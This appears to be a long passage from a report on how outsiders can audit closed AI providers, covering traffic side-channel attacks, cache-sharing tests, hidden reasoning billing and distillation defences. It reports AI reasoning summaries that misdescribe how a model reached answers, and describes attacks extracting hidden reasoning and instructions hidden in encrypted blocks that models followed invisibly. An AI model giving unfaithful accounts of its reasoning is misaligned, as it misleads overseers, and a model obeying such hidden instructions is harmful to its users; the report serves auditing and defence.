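An auditor's needs come close to a thief's when the auditor has to prove a model's identity. Signatures based on scores require an interface that exposes the final layer. Rankings are a middle option, but researchers have tested them only on models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and checking them requires a copy of the final layer. A provider could give longer lists to selected evaluators under contract, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest for log-probabilities, but the provider would then know which requests were tests.

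Cai and colleagues see more promise in a check that reveals no scores. Some recent chips can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a record of what ran there. The record could show that a closed model's parameters are the same as last month's without disclosing them, which would confirm the model's identity better than any log-probability. When the researchers ran Llama 3 8B this way on one Nvidia chip, output fell by less than 3% with 64 requests at a time, and by 15% with one. However, the provider has to install the system and publish the software that serves the model, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

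Until a provider does that, a handful of log-probabilities is the cheapest independent check on its model, and it works only while the provider keeps returning them. Outsiders have to monitor GPT-6 Astra through its text instead. In the French team's comparison, monitoring text cost about a thousand times as much as monitoring log-probabilities and missed far more.

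## Response times and packet sizes: whether privacy fixes also remove the audit signal

Providers have a stronger reason to hide packet sizes and delays than to hide log-probabilities. Log-probabilities reach only the customer who requests them, but anyone on the network path can observe packet sizes and delays, which can expose the conversations of people who don't know about the problem. Most fixes for this eavesdropping leave an auditor's measurements intact, because an auditor is usually a paying customer whose own computer decrypts the answer and discards any padding. The main conflict between privacy and auditing concerns caches that customers share, where one possible fix hides the sharing without ending it.

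### Why encrypted answers still vary

Some ciphers round each message up to a multiple of a fixed size, such as 16 bytes, which hides small differences in length. The ciphers that protect most web traffic today don't, so packet sizes follow token lengths. McDonald and Bar Or stress that this is not a flaw in the encryption, which was not designed to hide sizes. If a provider sent each answer in one piece, an eavesdropper would learn only its total size. An answer of 300 tokens, streamed one at a time, reveals 300 sizes and the 299 time gaps between them. Some services resend the whole text so far with every new token, but the growth from one message to the next still reveals the new token's length.

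The gaps between tokens depend on the content because of speculative decoding, in which a large model checks a small model's draft. If the answer counts from 1 to 100, the draft is nearly always right and the tokens arrive in bursts. If the answer is a list of random numbers, the large model often rejects the draft's first token, so the same amount of work yields only one token. Prompt caching changes only the delay before the first token.

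### From token lengths to topics

Word lengths alone reveal little about a sentence. If an eavesdropper knows every word except one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun, nearly 800,000 completions are still grammatical. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed the possibilities by training a language model to translate sequences of token lengths into text. They trained it on GPT-4's answers, which are full of stock phrases, and gave it each reconstructed sentence as context for the next.

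On 10,000 GPT-4 answers, the software captured the topic of the opening passage in 53% of cases. It came very close to the passage's wording in 27% of cases and matched it exactly in 13%. For whole answers, it captured the topic in 38% of cases.

The test for a captured topic is generous. It requires a similarity score above 0.5, a threshold the researchers based on a survey of 100 people. One real answer stated that alcohol can harm liver function, and the software's guess of "sleep patterns" counts as a success. The eavesdropper would learn that somebody had asked about alcohol and health, but would be wrong about which problem worried them.

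The attack was also less successful outside ideal conditions. Its success rate on the opening passage fell to 28% for topics unlike those in the training data, and was 18% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

Weiss and colleagues told the affected companies in February 2024. Most fixed their systems within a month, and several asked the researchers for advice. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to messages sent over six weeks.

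Hiding packet sizes does not hide their timing. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that delays alone could reveal which of two known requests a user had sent to GPT-3.5, with 95% accuracy. One request asked for the first 50 numbers and the other for 50 random ones, so the example suits the method unusually well. Against Claude 3 Opus, the same approach was right only 60% of the time, because Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which blurred the timing. But packet sizes were not hidden, so the researchers could tell how many tokens each packet held. Correcting for this raised their accuracy to 100%.

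A more realistic test, on ChatGPT's website, used both delays and packet sizes. Software could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time, and could pick the language of an answer from ten candidates about half the time. That accuracy is worrying when applied across many conversations, but it is too low to establish what any one person asked.

Providers can stop streaming and still leak the length of an answer. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, relied on the fact that a model takes roughly the same time over each token, so the total time $T$ for an answer of $n$ tokens is approximately

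$$T \approx c \cdot n$$

where $c$ is the time per token. At 20 milliseconds per token, an answer that takes six seconds has about 300 tokens. If the encrypted answer is about 1,200 bytes long, each token covers four bytes on average. Models split some languages into much shorter pieces than others, so this ratio gives a clue to the language. On three translation models that the researchers hosted themselves, they identified the target language with 76% to 83% precision over the network, after watching several requests from the same user.

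The paper also examines services that sort text into categories and explain each decision. A model may write longer explanations for negative reviews than for positive ones. Response times from GPT-4o, measured over the internet, revealed the category in 75% of cases. The eavesdropper must know what task the service performs and have profiled it beforehand, which is plausible for a specialised medical tool but much less so for a general chatbot.

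### Finding one conversation among thousands

A government doesn't need people's exact words to find those asking about a forbidden subject. McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested this kind of surveillance on 28 models in 2025, with the legality of money laundering as the target subject. They sent 100 phrasings of the question 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 97% on a measure of how well it found the target conversations while avoiding false alarms, compared with about 50% for guessing.

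Real targets are much rarer than that. In a projection with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering, the eavesdropper could find a fifth of the targets on the same 17 models with no false alarms.

That projection is fragile because it appears to rest on only about 2,300 ordinary conversations per model. When the eavesdropper tries to find half of the targets, the share of correct alarms drops from 100% to 10.5% for several models, which is exactly what one false alarm in a test of that size would produce. Zero false alarms in 2,300 conversations is compatible with a true rate of one in 770, which would flag about 13 innocent people for every real target. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about these numbers and expect attackers with more data, or with several conversations from the same person, to do better. The danger is real for people under surveillance, but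 the test is too small to show that precision would stay at 100% across a city's internet traffic.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI addressed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act, and several never answered.

In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) moved from inferring topics to reconstructing whole conversations. They looked at seven common ways of building a chatbot service and found full defences in only one. Their attacker first uses the same service as an ordinary customer and records thousands of conversations along with their traffic. Software then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic most resembles a stranger's encrypted traffic, and a language model writes a likely answer and then a likely prompt that fit the observed pattern.

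| Subject | Share of answers recovered | Share of prompts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 65% | 80% |
| Legal | 80% | 55% |

These are averages over several measures of similarity, so "80% recovered" doesn't mean that four words in five were correct. The attacker also has to know which service and model the victim is using, and both services dealt with a single narrow subject. A hospital's diagnosis tool fits that description, and a colleague with an account on it would be well placed to carry out the attack.

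The finding that only very large companies padded their messages may matter more than the reconstructions. A small firm that builds on another company's model often can't add padding, because it doesn't control the streaming format. The researchers also describe OpenAI's API as unpadded, which helps explain why it was still exposed in 2025, after the fixes of 2024. OpenAI now pads API streams by default.

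*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger comparison. They recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models and computed 168 statistics for each. In the test that compared kinds of evidence, software could identify the model in 96% of cases. Removing all the packet-size statistics left the result at 96%, as did removing all the timing statistics instead. Statistics on how packets cluster into bursts were enough on their own for 94%. A provider that pads packets without changing when they are sent should therefore expect some leakage to remain.

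The category of the prompt, such as code or summarisation, was harder to infer. The software picked the right one of six categories 67% of the time from the answer's traffic alone. All ten models ran on the researchers' own server, which did not pad its packets, and the software had to choose among models it had already seen. The results therefore most likely overstate what someone could learn about a company that has adopted the newer defences.

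Auditors also want to identify the model. The software could distinguish an ordinary Qwen model from a version trained further on scientific reasoning, roughly the kind of change a host might not mention. But the traffic also depends on the chips and the serving software, so a host that bought faster chips could appear to have switched models.

### Catching providers that share caches

The best timing-based audit checked something simpler, whether a provider lets one customer's prompts speed up responses to another's. Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). Sharing a cache creates a privacy risk that customers can't see in the text of an answer, and at the time few providers said which customers shared a cache.

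The researchers at Stanford sent a long prompt of random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending from another. If the accounts shared a cache, the second answer should start sooner. For comparison, they also timed entirely new random prompts, which no cache could contain. They asked for one token each time, so the response time was the delay before the first token.

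A single fast answer proves nothing, because networks and servers are erratic. The researchers therefore collected 250 times of each kind and compared the two distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Let $F_{\text{hit}}(t)$ be the share of possible cache hits that had answered by time $t$, and $F_{\text{miss}}(t)$ the same share for the new prompts. The test looks for the largest gap:

$$D = \max_t \left[ F_{\text{hit}}(t) - F_{\text{miss}}(t) \right]$$

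If 80% of the possible hits got responses within 0.3 seconds but only 10% of the new prompts did, $D$ would be at least 0.7. Without caching, both sets of times come from the same distribution, so $D$ should be small. The researchers reported caching only when a gap as large as the one they measured had less than a one in 100 million chance of arising without caching. They used an even stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service.

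Response-time tests detected caching at eight providers. At seven of them, customers from different organisations shared a cache: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic, the eighth, shared caches only within an organisation. OpenAI's sharing across organisations affected an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers for uses such as search. Its chat model GPT-4o mini shared caches only within an organisation.

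There are good reasons to trust these results. For GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, the test found the level of sharing that the companies' documentation described. The most expensive version of a test on a chat model cost $8.44, so a sceptic could repeat it. One author, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, where the audit found no problem. The paper discloses this and states that every provider was tested with the same procedure.

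A timing test that finds no caching is weaker evidence than one that finds it. DeepSeek openly cached prompts, and its usage data confirmed cache hits, yet its response times showed no difference between hits and misses. Other providers that passed may also have been caching in a way the test couldn't detect.

Gu and colleagues gave the providers at least 60 days' notice before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding service. Of the timing studies described here, this one led most directly to better conduct by providers, and the researchers needed no special access.

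The harm they prevented was probably modest. Gu and colleagues tried to recover other users' prompts piece by piece and couldn't do it in practice. One wrong token ruins all later guesses, and sending a guess puts it in the cache, which spoils any repeat measurement. An attacker who already knows most of a prompt, such as a standard form with a blank for a patient's name, would find this easier. Researchers have since published attacks that recover more, so the case for fixing shared caches is stronger now than in 2024.

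The audit also revealed an architectural detail that OpenAI had not published. Its model text-embedding-3-small answered faster when a new prompt shared only its beginning with an old one. The researchers checked that the output changed with the ending, so the service was not returning an old answer. In some embedding models, the calculation for each token depends on every other token, so a new ending makes the stored calculations useless. The speed-up meant that in OpenAI's model each token's calculation depends only on the tokens before it, as in chat models. This makes it a decoder-only transformer, assuming it is a transformer at all.

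Like the hidden dimension that log-probabilities reveal, this is a trade secret of limited use to a competitor. A customer can discover it with one account and a private cache, without exposing anyone else's data, so separating customers' caches protects their privacy but doesn't keep this secret hidden.

### What the fixes leave measurable

Padding protects against eavesdropping by changing how an encrypted answer looks from outside, whereas a separate cache changes how the provider handles customers' prompts.

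| Fix | What an eavesdropper still sees | What a paying customer can still measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Timing and approximate length | Everything | Some bandwidth |
| Tokens in batches | A coarser pattern | Total time and the delay before the first batch | Text arrives in jumps |
| Fake packets | A blurred pattern | Everything | Two to three times the traffic |
| Constant sending rate | Approximate total length | Total time; fine timing only at high rates | Bandwidth at high rates, delay at low ones |
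| Whole answer at once | Total size and time | Total time | A long wait for the first word |
| Random delay | Noisier timing | Averages over many requests | Slower answers |
| Separate caches | No change | Whether accounts share a cache | Repeated work on common prompts |
| Delay on every cache hit | No change | Sharing becomes invisible in the timing | Customers lose the speed of caching |
| No caching | No change | That repeated prompts are no faster | Full processing of every prompt |

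Padding barely hinders auditors, because the customer's software recognises the random characters and discards them. An auditor can also check that the padding works by recording a test account's encrypted traffic and running a published attack on the recording. Zhang, Wu and colleagues used much the same method to compare defences across services.

Padding isn't a complete defence. When McDonald and Bar Or at Microsoft tested it on GPT-4o mini, their classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. They still judged that padding probably ended the practical risk from current attacks. This is plausible because real targets are rare, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Adding fake packets reduced the score by a similar amount but created much more traffic.

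Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most models tested. But the attack's score against OpenAI's version of GPT-4o mini fell by less than four points, and the researchers could not explain why. The attack also scored 91% against Claude 3 Haiku, which already sent about six tokens at a time. Larger batches help more. The attack scored 82% and 84% against two Gemini models that sent about 55 tokens at a time, though readers would see their answers arrive about a paragraph at a time.

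Sending messages at a constant rate hides the timing of the tokens. Carlini and Nasr calculated that a message every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but would raise bandwidth by 50% to 300%, because many messages would be empty. With a message every 80 milliseconds, the extra bandwidth would fall below 10%, but each token would arrive 4 to 13 milliseconds later on average. Those figures come from 2024 models. At the slower rate, a 300-token answer takes at least 24 seconds however fast the model is, so the added delay grows as models speed up. An eavesdropper could still estimate the answer's length from when the stream ends, unless the provider kept sending empty messages afterwards.

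An auditor would lose some information under the slower rate. Carlini and Nasr found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was equally fast on easy and hard requests, an early 2024 version was 10% faster on easy ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on them. OpenAI had evidently changed how it served the model. The timing pattern they had learned for GPT-3.5 also suddenly stopped working after a month, probably for a similar reason. These observations are evidence of a provider's conduct, but they are not very important, because speculative decoding, done properly, leaves the large model's answers unchanged and gives customers little to complain about. A sudden change in speed is useful mainly as a reason to run a better test.

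A moderate random delay could frustrate much of the snooping on other users' prompts and still let auditors detect caching, though it would slow responses for everybody. Suppose a cache hit saves 0.3 seconds and the provider adds random delays with a standard deviation of half a second. A single request would then not reliably reveal a hit. But an auditor who compares 250 possible hits with 250 misses can estimate the average saving to within about 0.045 seconds, and would easily see the difference. The auditor can collect that many measurements by using a new random prompt for each one. Someone trying to confirm a stranger's prompt gets only one useful attempt, because that attempt puts the prompt in the cache.

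### Ending the sharing or disguising it

Giving each user a separate cache removes the privacy problem, because one user's prompt can't produce a cache hit for another. It also leaves the audit possible. Anyone with two accounts can repeat the Stanford test, and finding no sharing is informative because the test would probably have detected it. A cache for each organisation is nearly as good, but an application that serves all its users through one account has to separate them itself.

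Gu and colleagues also mention delaying every cache hit until it takes as long as a miss. The provider still saves computing power, but customers lose the faster responses. The audit also stops working, because an honest provider with separate caches and a provider that pools everybody's prompts would produce the same response times.

If cache hits were perfectly disguised, it's not obvious that anyone would be harmed, since the stored calculations don't change the answers and no stranger could learn what they contained. But customers would have to trust that the disguise was perfect, and it would have to cover more than timing. A bill that discounted cached tokens would reveal a hit. Gu and colleagues also noticed that OpenAI's embedding model returned slightly different numbers when it used the cache, each off by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001, so a delay alone might not have hidden the hits.

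*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more selective version. The system counts how many different continuations people have tried after the same sensitive beginning, since someone guessing a secret has to try many while ordinary users try few. Once the count passes a limit, the system delays the whole answer so that a hit looks like a natural miss. Everyone else still gets the faster responses. In tests on models from three families, the system reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly the level of random guessing. The paper does not claim that the system hides what the first few guesses reveal.

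Given its design, Mirage would probably leave the Stanford audit working, because the audit tries one continuation after each of hundreds of random beginnings, which is nearly the opposite of what someone stealing prompts does. This is a lucky result of how the audit works, and a provider could easily extend the delay to any traffic it found suspicious.

Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow responses. Yan and Zhang found that isolating customers raised the typical delay before the first token by about 45% on a model with 14 billion parameters, and several-fold on smaller models under heavy load. Gu and colleagues expected little performance loss, because different customers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Both can be right for different services. Prompts overlap a lot on a host where thousands of applications use the same public template, and very little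 at a provider whose customers write their own instructions.

OpenAI and Anthropic were already separating organisations' caches for their chat models in 2024, so a large provider can evidently manage without sharing caches between organisations. A host whose customers' prompts overlap more could share only public templates, which contain no secrets, and keep everything else separate. Gu and colleagues also want providers to publish who shares a cache with whom. Publishing this doesn't slow responses, and customers can check it by timing them, as long as the provider doesn't disguise its cache hits.

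## Hidden reasoning and token counts: what concealment protects and what it hides

Customers can check a provider's statement about its caches by timing the answers, but they have no comparably good way to check the number of reasoning tokens on their bills. Hidden reasoning often accounts for most of the cost. Providers hide it mainly because competitors can train on it. Experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that hiding reasoning makes copying less effective but doesn't prevent it. It also leaves customers unable to verify most of what they pay for, and with less evidence to examine when a model starts to do something they didn't want.

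### Why providers hide what they charge for

A reasoning trace contains attempts, checks and dead ends that the final answer leaves out. A competitor that trains a model on traces can therefore teach it how to reach answers as well as the answers themselves. OpenAI says it protects its traces partly because they can help others reproduce a model's capabilities. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google once let users read Gemini's reasoning and then quickly hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Academics also lost a resource, since some prominent early research on reasoning had built on Gemini.

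Developers also hide reasoning for safety. They train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but they are wary of penalising a model's reasoning, because the model might learn to disguise it instead. A model may therefore reason through a dangerous subject before giving a harmless answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which Claude's hidden reasoning contained harmful details that its answer omitted.

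Charging for hidden reasoning is reasonable, since a model produces reasoning tokens the same way as answer tokens and uses computing power for each. The problem is that the same company counts the tokens, sends the bill and withholds the text.

### A ten-cent bill

Suppose a model writes 9,500 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 500-token answer. If $m$ is the number of hidden tokens and $n$ the number of visible ones, the share that the customer can count is

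$$\frac{n}{m+n} = \frac{500}{9{,}500 + 500} = 5\%$$

At $10 per million output tokens, the bill is ten cents, of which the customer can check half a cent. If the provider overstated the hidden tokens by 20%, it would report 11,400 of them and charge 11.9 cents for the same answer.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *CoIn* that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. They describe what a dishonest provider could do but do not accuse any company of doing it.

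A provider could inflate a bill by overstating the number of tokens used, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls naive inflation. It could also pad the reasoning with cheap filler and report the total accurately. Padding is harder to catch because the tokens exist and only their usefulness is in doubt.

### Checking a count without the text

The simplest check is whether the reported count is plausible. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) proposes estimating how much reasoning a request should have needed. In one of its examples, the provider reports 2,624 reasoning tokens. If similar questions usually take 2,000 to 3,000, that count is plausible, but 20,000 would look suspicious. A single high count is still weak evidence that the provider inflated it, because a model sometimes pursues a wrong approach and uses several times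 its usual number of tokens.

Response times provide another rough check. At 20 milliseconds per token, a model needs 200 seconds to generate 10,000 tokens. A provider that claimed 10,000 tokens after 50 seconds would need to explain the fourfold increase in speed. An overcharge of 20% would be much harder to detect, because server speeds can vary by that much.

Sun and colleagues, at the University of Maryland, wanted a stricter test that still kept the reasoning secret. Their system, CoIn, relies on a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data. It is practically impossible to find different data that give the same code. The provider first converts each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint, using software that the auditor chooses. It hashes the fingerprints, then hashes the results in pairs until a single code remains. For four fingerprints, $a$ to $d$, the final code is

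$$R = H\big(H(H(a), H(b)),\; H(H(c), H(d))\big)$$

The provider gives $R$ to the auditor. If the auditor then asks for $c$, the provider must supply $c$ along with $H(d)$ and $H(H(a), H(b))$, and the auditor checks that they produce $R$. The provider can't invent a fingerprint at that point, because the result wouldn't match $R$. With 9,500 tokens, each check takes 14 such hashes, which is trivial for a computer.

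This catches a provider that reports tokens it never produced. To catch filler, CoIn uses two small classifiers. One judges whether sampled tokens belong in their surrounding passage, and the other judges whether the passage is related to the answer. If the sampled passages look wrong, the auditor samples more. If the provider never passes, the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

In tests on reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, whose traces are public, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated responses when the researchers added three fabricated tokens for every genuine one. That much inflation would turn the 9,500 hidden tokens in the example into 38,000. When a tenth of the tokens were fabricated, the detection rate was 40.1%.

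Sun and colleagues reply that a provider has less to gain from cheating on that scale. This is true of a single bill, but a provider that added a cent to each of a billion bills would make $10 million. Repeated audits would help. If each audit had an independent 40.1% chance of catching the fraud, five would have a combined chance of

$$1 - (1 - 0.401)^5 \approx 92\%$$

But an honest provider would also fail some of them. The classifier that compares passages with answers rejected about 12% of genuine passages. The researchers showed its failures to a language model, which also misjudged 36.7% of the genuine passages. Real reasoning includes digressions, which can look like padding.

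CoIn also needs an auditor both sides trust and a provider willing to cooperate. An honest company might cooperate to prove its honesty, but it would have to reveal fingerprints for 38% to 49% of the passages in an ordinary response, depending on passage length. Sun and colleagues found that a dishonest auditor could use this material to reconstruct the gist, though not the wording.

A later paper, *Token Inflation* (2026), reports that a provider could defeat CoIn with plausible-looking reasoning that was reused or fabricated, inflating its token counts by 1,469% on average without detection. At that rate, the ten-cent bill would come to about $1.50. The hashes show that the provider committed itself to a text of a certain length, but not that the model wrote the text or needed it to answer the question.

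Publishing the reasoning would not fully solve the problem either. *Token Inflation* also examines a statistical audit of providers' reports and finds that, even with the full text visible, a provider could overcharge by 50.85% overall by mixing overstatements with understatements. Software can often split the same text into tokens in more than one way, for example "strawberry" as one token or as "straw" and "berry". A customer can count the tokens in the usual split but can't prove that the model used it. Charging by the character would remove that ambiguity, but it would not stop a provider from adding filler.

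Token counts are hard to audit because the provider produces the evidence that would be used against it. The sealed hardware that Cai and colleagues recommend for proving a model's identity might also help, since it could sign a token count as the model runs. Until something like this exists, customers can detect only crude inflation of the counts.

### What the encrypted blocks contained

In the summer of 2026, outsiders were briefly able to read the reasoning behind the summaries and token counts. Providers often return a model's reasoning to the customer as an encrypted block. The customer's software sends the block back with the next message, so the model can continue where it left off without the provider having to store the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not tie these blocks to the conversation or model that produced them, which allowed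 the researchers to read them. They told the companies before publishing in August, and the providers have since fixed the flaw.

The cryptographer Matthew Green had reported the underlying weakness in May. He says the providers did not acknowledge at the time that it had any security implications. They acted after researchers showed what the blocks contained. Mascellino (2026), in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, reports that the security firm Xint later disclosed another flaw that exposed the raw reasoning of OpenAI's models, so the August fixes did not stop every way of extracting it.

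The most immediate harm was to users. Developers often publish records of their work with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such records from public websites, read the 315,320 encrypted blocks in them, and recovered 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. Those from real users' sessions, rather than software tests with invented people, included 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

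Only 0.3% of the blocks contained anything private, but 4.9% of the sessions did, because each session had many blocks. A common cause was users asking the model to remove secrets from a project before publishing it. The model would list those secrets in its hidden reasoning, and the user would then publish the cleaned project along with an unreadable block that contained the passwords. In the real users' sessions, 64 of the 704 private items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

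The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them. They expect private company logs to contain more, but did not test this. Their finding weakens the idea that concealing reasoning concerns only a provider and its rivals. Encryption prevented users from finding their own passwords but did not protect those passwords from strangers. Encryption could also conceal an attack, as the researchers demonstrated by hiding instructions in encrypted blocks, which models followed without any sign in the visible conversation.

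### What outsiders learned about the models

The recovered reasoning allowed a rare check on the providers' bills. On most of 120 programming problems, its length closely followed the number of reasoning tokens the providers had reported. This is reassuring, because if a provider had doubled its counts, the mismatch should have been clear.

The comparison is not quite an audit, because Panfilov and colleagues assumed that the billed counts were exact and used them to judge whether they had recovered the reasoning faithfully. They also measured the recovered text with the provider's own counter, so they would not have noticed if it overcounted every text by 10%. The comparison also can't rule out filler, which would have appeared in both the bill and the recovered text.

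The summaries were worse. On one competition geometry problem, the summary from Claude Opus 4.8 described a methodical solution that began with the law of cosines. In the recovered reasoning, the model identified the problem as a known one and stated the correct answer, 60, before doing any work. An evaluator who read only the summary would credit Claude with solving a problem that it had probably remembered.

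Panfilov and colleagues describe a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries but give no rate, so it isn't clear how often customers get a misleading one. They also found garbled passages in the original reasoning, more often in OpenAI's models than in Claude or Gemini. A customer who reads a tidy summary of such a passage could think the model's reasoning was clearer than it was.

The researchers also tested whether other companies' models behaved as if they had learned from the hidden reasoning. For each of 30 difficult questions, they gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 the first 1% of Claude's reasoning and let Kimi write the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. They measured how many words and short phrases Kimi's answer shared with the opening of Claude's answer.

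| Model | Questions | Overlap without Claude's opening | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Science and mathematics | 0.160 | 0.305 |
| Kimi K3 | Other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling | Science and mathematics | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling | Other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Kimi's answers moved towards Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions. The answers of Inkling, another open model, barely changed. An opening from Inkling had no significant effect on Kimi, which suggests that Kimi was not simply imitating any reasoning it received. In a separate test, passages from Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol were much more predictable to Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 than to two other open models.

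This fits the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, and unlike the accusers' evidence, it comes with a published method and numbers. It does not prove the accusation, because Kimi could have picked up Claude's manner from answers that other people had posted online. Panfilov and colleagues say they cannot establish distillation because they had few questions, imperfectly recovered reasoning, and no control over how other companies served the open models. By fixing the flaw, the providers also stopped outsiders from collecting new traces for a larger test, which might have helped companies that want to prove they have been copied.

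### Whether a summary is enough for a copy

Concealing the full reasoning traces would have little point if a competitor could learn as much from summaries. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes an experiment that tested this. A model in the same class as GPT-6 Astra did programming and defensive security work. OpenAI then trained two copies of a weaker model, one on the summaries customers see and the other on the full reasoning. Both copies then had a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for correct results.

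*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports scores on two security tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as web browsers. A model's reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning it could use in the test, measured in tokens weighted by OpenAI.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
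|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, the model trained on full traces won every comparison. OpenAI concludes that a large number of traces, even from authorised work, can teach skills that apply well beyond that work, and that protecting the traces limits the transfer of ability.

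At the small budget, the result is reversed. The model trained on full traces may have learned to reason at length and then run out of tokens, though that is only a guess. Serious attackers would presumably pay for the larger budget, so the largest-budget results matter more for security. For everyday products, where long reasoning is expensive, full traces could be less valuable than the headline result suggests.

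The table also shows that a copier without the traces can make up for some of what it misses by running its own reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on summaries scored 26.2% and 30.6% on the two tests, compared with the other model's 20.3% and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. A copier would do better still with both the traces and reinforcement learning.

Anthropic ran a similar comparison. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The model with only summaries scored 11% to 27% lower, in relative terms, in this test and in OpenAI's two tests at the largest budget after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's gaps were wider before reinforcement learning.

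That is a worthwhile obstacle, but a company that wants to release a competitive model could tolerate it. Copiers can narrow the gap further. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers approximated GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning using only its answers and summaries. Training a small model on that approximation raised its score on a set of mathematics problems to 76.0%, compared with 68.4% for training on answers alone.

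Both companies have an interest in showing that reasoning is worth protecting, and OpenAI tested only one student model and one training method, though it plans to try others. The direction of the result is still believable, because two rival companies found it on different tasks and OpenAI reported a comparison that went against its own argument.

### How well the new defences work

OpenAI changed its defences after the July campaign. It now trains its models to refuse requests for their reasoning, and uses classifiers to check customers' inputs for attempts to extract it and the models' outputs for leaks. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it and stops older, less protected models from reading a newer model's reasoning.

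OpenAI tested its protections for hidden reasoning by having six AI models attack its systems, changing tactics as they went, with only the information available to an outside user. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier question succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞. For the question the model was currently answering, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

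At those rates, 16,000 attempts on earlier questions would have yielded about 8,600 traces before and 32 afterwards. That would be a very large improvement, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and the two models differ in more than their defences. Real attackers will also invent methods that the test did not include. The first figure also means that OpenAI's flagship model of September revealed its hidden reasoning in more than half of these attempts.

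Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence, from real traffic instead of a test, suggesting that distillers now collect 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a narrower version of the claim, which covers only the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. The narrower version is easier to believe because anyone with an account can still buy ordinary answers.

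Anthropic also took its own measurements, and it can count only the extraction it recognises. If some copiers switched to a method Anthropic can't detect, its figures would show a success. No outsider has the data to check either company's result, though an evaluator with the right access could repeat OpenAI's test.

Concealment also causes problems for honest customers. When a developer's software shortens or edits an earlier part of a conversation, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that came after the change. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, can make the answer worse, and adds hidden tokens to the bill. OpenAI advises developers to add to conversations without rewriting them, and offers a tool that shortens them safely. Anthropic has also asked some developers to change their software, and says its filters rarely block legitimate requests.

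If a provider ties a block to its conversation, the customer still has the block, and its length gives some idea of how much the model reasoned. Users of Claude Code relied on that length when they suspected that Claude was reasoning less. Panfilov and colleagues also suggest a more thorough fix, in which the provider keeps all reasoning on its own servers and gives customers only a random identifier. That would protect passwords in published records, but it would leave customers with only response times as an independent clue to the length of the reasoning.

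### Agents that go wrong

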